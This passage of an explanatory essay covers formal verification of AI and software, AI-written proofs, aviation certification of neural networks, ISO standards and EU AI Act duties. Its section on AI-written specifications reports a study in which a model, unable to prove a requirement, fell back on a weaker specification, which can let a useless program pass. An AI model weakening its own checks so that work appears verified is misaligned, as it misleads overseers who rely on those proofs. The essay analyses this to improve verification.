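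Results in physical domains are modest so far. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled its processes mathematically and identified promising uses. The team is working with companies to build and test products, but ARIA does not report a verified system in operation.

Work in cybersecurity can build on an earlier success, the US programme HACMS. It put verified components such as seL4 into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each system. It has not yet announced the winners of the preceding call.

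### Proofs and specifications written by AI

The program that checks a proof may need only a few hundred lines of code, and AI systems have quickly become better at writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of theorems from the MetaMath mathematical library in 2020, and a system from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022.

Verified programs also need a specification, and an AI system has more opportunities to make mistakes here. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to translate ten short Python functions into WhyML, a language for verified programs. The model also wrote the specifications. An automatic prover checked each result, and the model had up to ten attempts to correct its errors.

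| Type of function | Average attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choices | 1.5 | all verified |
| "For" loops | 4 | verified, in one case only at the tenth attempt |
| "While" loops | 5.5 | one failure, a sorting function |

Nine successes out of ten on such short functions are weak evidence about larger programs or newer models. About half of the errors came from missing knowledge, mostly of the verification tool's libraries, and better instructions might fix those errors. More troublingly, when the model could not prove a complex requirement, it fell back on the simplest specification.

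For example, a specification for sorting has to require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that turns the list 3, 1, 2 into an empty list would satisfy the specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A model that omits this condition may find a valid proof for a useless program, and a success rate based only on accepted proofs would count this as a success.

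The proofs also apply to the WhyML version, not the original Python. For a function that adds up a list, the model eventually replaced the loop with another method, so the proof covers a different algorithm. ARIA hopes that proof checkers will give AI models feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof covers all cases. This is true if somebody else sets the specification, but a model that can change it can also cheat by weakening the requirement.

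Translating ordinary language into logic can fail in a similar way. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI*, describe a request to schedule a meeting. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday, so Tuesday is the only day they can all meet.

The language model's first formula states that each person is free on at least one of the days named and that all three share a free day, but it omits that they are busy on the other days. A solver could therefore treat everyone as free on Monday too and propose that day, which would satisfy the formula even though David, Emma and Alex are not all free then. Zhang and colleagues suggest having other language models criticise the formula and changing the request slightly to see whether the results still agree. Such checks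 can catch omissions, but models that misinterpret the request in the same way may agree on the same wrong formula.

### What stays expensive when proofs are cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps, and wanted people to keep control of the specification. By 2026, Ammann expected trust to rest increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the proofs. Many people expect costs to shift toward specifications and assumptions too.

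The seL4 kernel shows why: proving it correct took five times as much work as designing and writing it. If AI reduced the work of such a proof a hundredfold, the proof would take about six weeks of work, less than the design. Nobody has measured how much of the work would then go into the specification. Even the seL4 team's figure for rewriting its specification includes repairs to older proofs.

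AI can also make specifications easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two versions differ. The two sorting requirements differ on the empty list, for example, and a programmer who sees this knows at once which to choose. Proofs that are easy to produce also help people find gaps in a specification. Anyone who asks the solver whether the meeting could take place on Thursday will discover that the first formula is incomplete.

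This kind of checking is much less effective when people disagree. Bob and the manufacturer can look at the same crash, understand every line of the model and still choose different values of d. More examples would show them how often the choice matters, but someone with authority would have to set the value.

For software, the claim is plausible. Specification will probably become the largest part of the work, though the total amount of work may fall sharply. In physical domains, the world model may take more work than either the specification or the proof. The supply-chain team conducted 80 interviews to understand an industry whose processes people had at least designed. Modelling which DNA sequences make people ill would take years of laboratory experiments, which faster proofs would not shorten.

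## What regulators and standards bodies accept as proof

Even an easily produced proof is of little use to a manufacturer if the authority that approves its product wants different evidence. Aviation authorities already accept some formal proofs for ordinary software, so their rules for AI show fairly clearly which properties they expect a company to prove and which they handle in other ways.

### Why neural networks don't fit the rules for aircraft software

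The main standard for software on board aircraft, DO-178C, sorts software by how bad a failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At higher levels, developers must supply more evidence. They test each requirement and trace it to the code, and measure which parts of the code the tests run. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs.

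*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that aviation proves "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds" are possible for complex systems, and that AI regulation lacks them. The comparison is only partly right, because aviation's software standard, DO-178C, prescribes a development process and sets no failure rate for the code. Targets such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours apply to whole systems.

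Neural networks are a poor fit for this way of working. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that nobody can trace a single weight in a network to a requirement. Measuring which code the tests have run also stops being useful. If an ordinary program warns the pilot below 1,000 feet, a test at 5,000 feet never runs the warning code, so the measurement reveals a gap. A network performs all its multiplications at any altitude, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

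### Where EASA expects formal methods

On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, proposed its first rules on AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. The agency had already set out what evidence it expects in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper lists objectives and, for each, "anticipated means of compliance", which is the evidence EASA expects to accept. These are some of the objectives in EASA's paper:

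| What the applicant must show | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|
| The trained model performs well | results on test data |
| It behaves as required | tests that cover every requirement |
| It is robust in adverse conditions | tests, for instance with snow or fog; formal methods are "promising" |
| It will work on new data | a statistical limit on the error, checked on test data |
| Installing it on the aircraft has not changed its properties | specific methods, such as formal methods, "expected to be necessary" |

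EASA adds that formal methods for robustness currently seem limited to "local evaluations", such as a proof about small changes to one photograph. It also considers them useful without a proof, because a solver can search for inputs that fool the network and developers can add these to the training data.

The objective on new data calls for a different kind of mathematics. In its simplest form, a statistical limit says that, with confidence 1 − α, the true error rate is at most

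measured error rate + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

where n is the number of independent test cases. With 10,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases. The limit holds only if the test cases resemble those the aircraft will meet, so the applicant also has to declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them.

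Formal methods have their strongest role in the last row of the table. Engineers usually simplify a trained network before they install it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. If f is the trained network and g the installed one, the requirement is

for every x in the permitted range, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ t

where t is the tolerance. Suppose f(x) = 0.34x and the aircraft's computer stores one decimal place, so that g(x) = 0.3x. With t = 0.2, tests at x = 1, 2 and 3 all pass, since the largest difference is 0.12. At x = 10 the difference is 0.4, which a proof attempt for the whole range from 0 to 10 would discover. A tool for real networks first tries to establish such a limit quickly and uses a slower, exact method if that fails, according to Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*.

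This requirement uses the trained network as the specification, so it avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian but cannot reveal a mistake in the trained network. Elsewhere, the concept paper is less strict and lists formal methods as one of three options, alongside analysing the implementation and getting the same results on the same test data.

EASA's rule for engineering tools could help AI systems that write proofs. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, as EASA (2026) explains in a paper for an aviation conference. A small proof checker would verify the proof in this way, but not the specification.

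### Which aircraft functions qualify

In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried using formal methods to examine whether a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last was stable, robust and behaved as intended. One plausible requirement is that more wear must never lengthen the estimated life. Like the monotonicity rule for loans, this requirement compares two runs of the model. Their report concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

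Ground staff use the bearing estimates to plan maintenance, so a wrong estimate is less urgent than a wrong turn during a near collision. EASA will initially not accept AI components at levels A or B, which cover aviation's most safety-critical functions, no matter how good the evidence is or how easily safety can be written as a formula. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain this by limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods.

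The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. It agreed with Collins on how to approve a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. This is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, training data and test results.

European and American standards bodies are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first version covers only levels C and D. The FAA worries that the standard focuses more on how developers work than on what the finished model does. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including the model's expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for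 the end of the year.

### Explainability and ethics in aviation

EASA defines explainability as giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and inspectors need this information to find faults, while pilots and controllers need it to decide whether to follow the application's advice. Part of the definition could become a formula, such as a rule that an explanation must appear within two seconds, but checking whether a pilot understands the explanation under pressure requires trials with pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA expects additional safety measures where people cannot fully understand a model's internal logic. A company can therefore partly make up for a poor explanation.

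In its 2026 paper, EASA asks for "evidence" that a system performs its function "safely and reliably", but for "consideration" of fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. Its individual ethical objectives are nevertheless worded as absolutes. In a presentation, EASA says that a system working with people must bear "no risk" of creating attachment or manipulating its users, and must have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". Taken literally, "no risk" is stricter than any robustness requirement in the concept paper. But an applicant would have to define manipulation before anyone could prove its absence, and would probably submit a documented assessment instead of a proof.

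EASA's grouping differs from the rule of thumb in two places. It puts reliability with safety, although much of the evidence for reliability is statistical. It puts privacy with ethics, although privacy has one of the most thoroughly studied formal definitions. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list privacy as an ethical matter alongside unfair bias, environmental impact and the loss of human skills.

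The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* treats explainability and ethics together. It says the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover either, so it proposes a special condition. EASA has surveyed aviation professionals, and Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that their average acceptance of eight hypothetical uses was 4.4 out of 7. Such a score can help an agency set priorities, but it arguably measures how comfortable professionals are with these uses, not whether a system is fair.

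The rules are not final. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not published its responses to comments on the 2025 proposal by September 2026, and a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and of operations without a human user present.

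### A standard for robustness and a report on bias

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess four kinds of properties of a neural network:

- **Stability:** the answer stays the same throughout a set of inputs.
- **Sensitivity:** the output changes by no more than a stated amount.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that influence the answer are the ones that should.
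- **Reachability:** a system that acts step by step does or does not reach certain states.

The standard covers suitable techniques, including solvers, and their use from development to operation, but it leaves the user to define the set of inputs and then the criterion the network must meet. The set might be all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while one proves stability for pixel changes of up to 8 and the other for changes of up to 1. For the relevance property, an expert must also say which inputs should matter.

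ISO/IEC TR 24027, which covers bias, is a technical report, so it informs readers but sets no requirements. It describes where bias can come from and how to measure it, with formulas that include demographic parity and equalised odds (equal error rates). It does not specify which formula a company should satisfy. Because definitions of fairness conflicted in the COMPAS case, requiring one formula for every use would be hard to defend, but a standard for a narrower use, such as consumer credit, could require one.

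Both documents leave the decisive choices to the user. A customer can at least rank two stability proofs by strictness, but cannot rank two conflicting definitions of fairness that way.

### The high-risk duties of the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Waller's slides quote parts of the articles on risk management and data. The table separates what a formula could express from the rest.

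| Duty | A formula could express | Process or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | a limit on how often a named failure occurs | finding the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and deciding which are acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | each group's share of the data compared with its share of a population | choosing the population and examining "possible biases" |
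| Transparency (Article 13) | the instructions contain every required item | whether users can interpret the output |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | the system halts within a set time after a stop command | whether the supervisor notices the problem in time |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | a maximum error rate on stated data | which level is "appropriate" |
| Robustness (Article 15) | stable answers under stated disturbances | which errors and faults to expect |
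| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | a rule on where data may flow | which attackers to assume |

The stop command is the simplest case, since a halt within a fixed time is a safety property, but the Act does not set the time limit. None of these articles gives a number that a system must reach for safety, accuracy or fairness. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, includes a table of following distances.

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the details. If a provider follows one that the EU has officially published, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding duty. Following an ordinary international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not create this presumption by itself. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have fallen behind, and in November 2025 the European Commission gave this delay as a reason for its proposal to postpone the duties. The first draft to reach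 public consultation concerned quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

For most of the listed uses, the provider will assess its own system and keep the documents for the authorities. The provider could include a formal proof in these documents, but the Act does not require one for any of these duties. By contrast, an employer covered by New York's Local Law 144 needs an independent auditor.

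Laws on the most capable AI models rely even more on documents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not say how improbable the incident has to be. In the harm formula for general-purpose systems, this would set a threshold for the loss but leave δ open. Developers must say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but they need not hire an auditor. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an independent audit every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The auditor could have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan, but that would not have shown whether the plan limited the risk enough.

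### What the research literature can show

If researchers prove safety and robustness far more often than fairness, regulators may be asking for the kinds of proof that already exist. Newcomb and Ochoa's systematic review seems a good place to check. They searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed work from 2020 to June 2025 and found 916 papers. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept 46 that applied formal methods directly to machine learning and reported experiments. Of these, 16 appeared in 2023, more than in any other year.

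The review sorts these studies by technique into eight groups, such as solvers, runtime monitoring and "shielding", which blocks unsafe actions. It does not sort them by property, and counting them that way would be misleading because of how the papers were selected. A paper had to match search terms for safety or quality and for safety-critical systems, and Newcomb and Ochoa then excluded cybersecurity and explainability. This process would rarely have included a proof about a loan program or a differentially private database, so the 46 papers cannot show how much work of that kind exists.

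Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues do report an uneven spread in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. They call robustness one of the most pervasive properties in verification and fairness an "ethical hot-spot". They also say that developers who try to make networks fairer during training often check the result by experiment instead of proof.

One explanation is that the properties differ. Group fairness requires a model of the population, and a useful explanation requires a person who understands it. Researchers can study local robustness without either, since a set of 10,000 labelled photographs provides 10,000 robustness tasks.

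The other explanation is that people have put more work into robustness. Competitions reward faster solvers for robustness problems, and each new tool makes the next proof easier. EASA's research followed the same pattern. Its MLEAP project studied robustness, data quality and performance on new data, while EASA's work on ethics included a survey. Dolcetti and colleagues want authorities to require guarantees before companies can sell machine-learning systems. This would give companies a reason to pay for proofs of other properties too.

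Existing solvers can check, without a population model, whether changing an applicant's recorded sex ever changes the result. If proofs that it never does are much rarer than proofs of robustness, lack of demand explains the gap better than the difficulty of the property. For equal error rates, difficulty does explain much of the gap, because a bank cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. More funding could pay for better data, for example from a trial in which the bank lends to some applicants it would normally refuse, but the bank would have to accept the losses.
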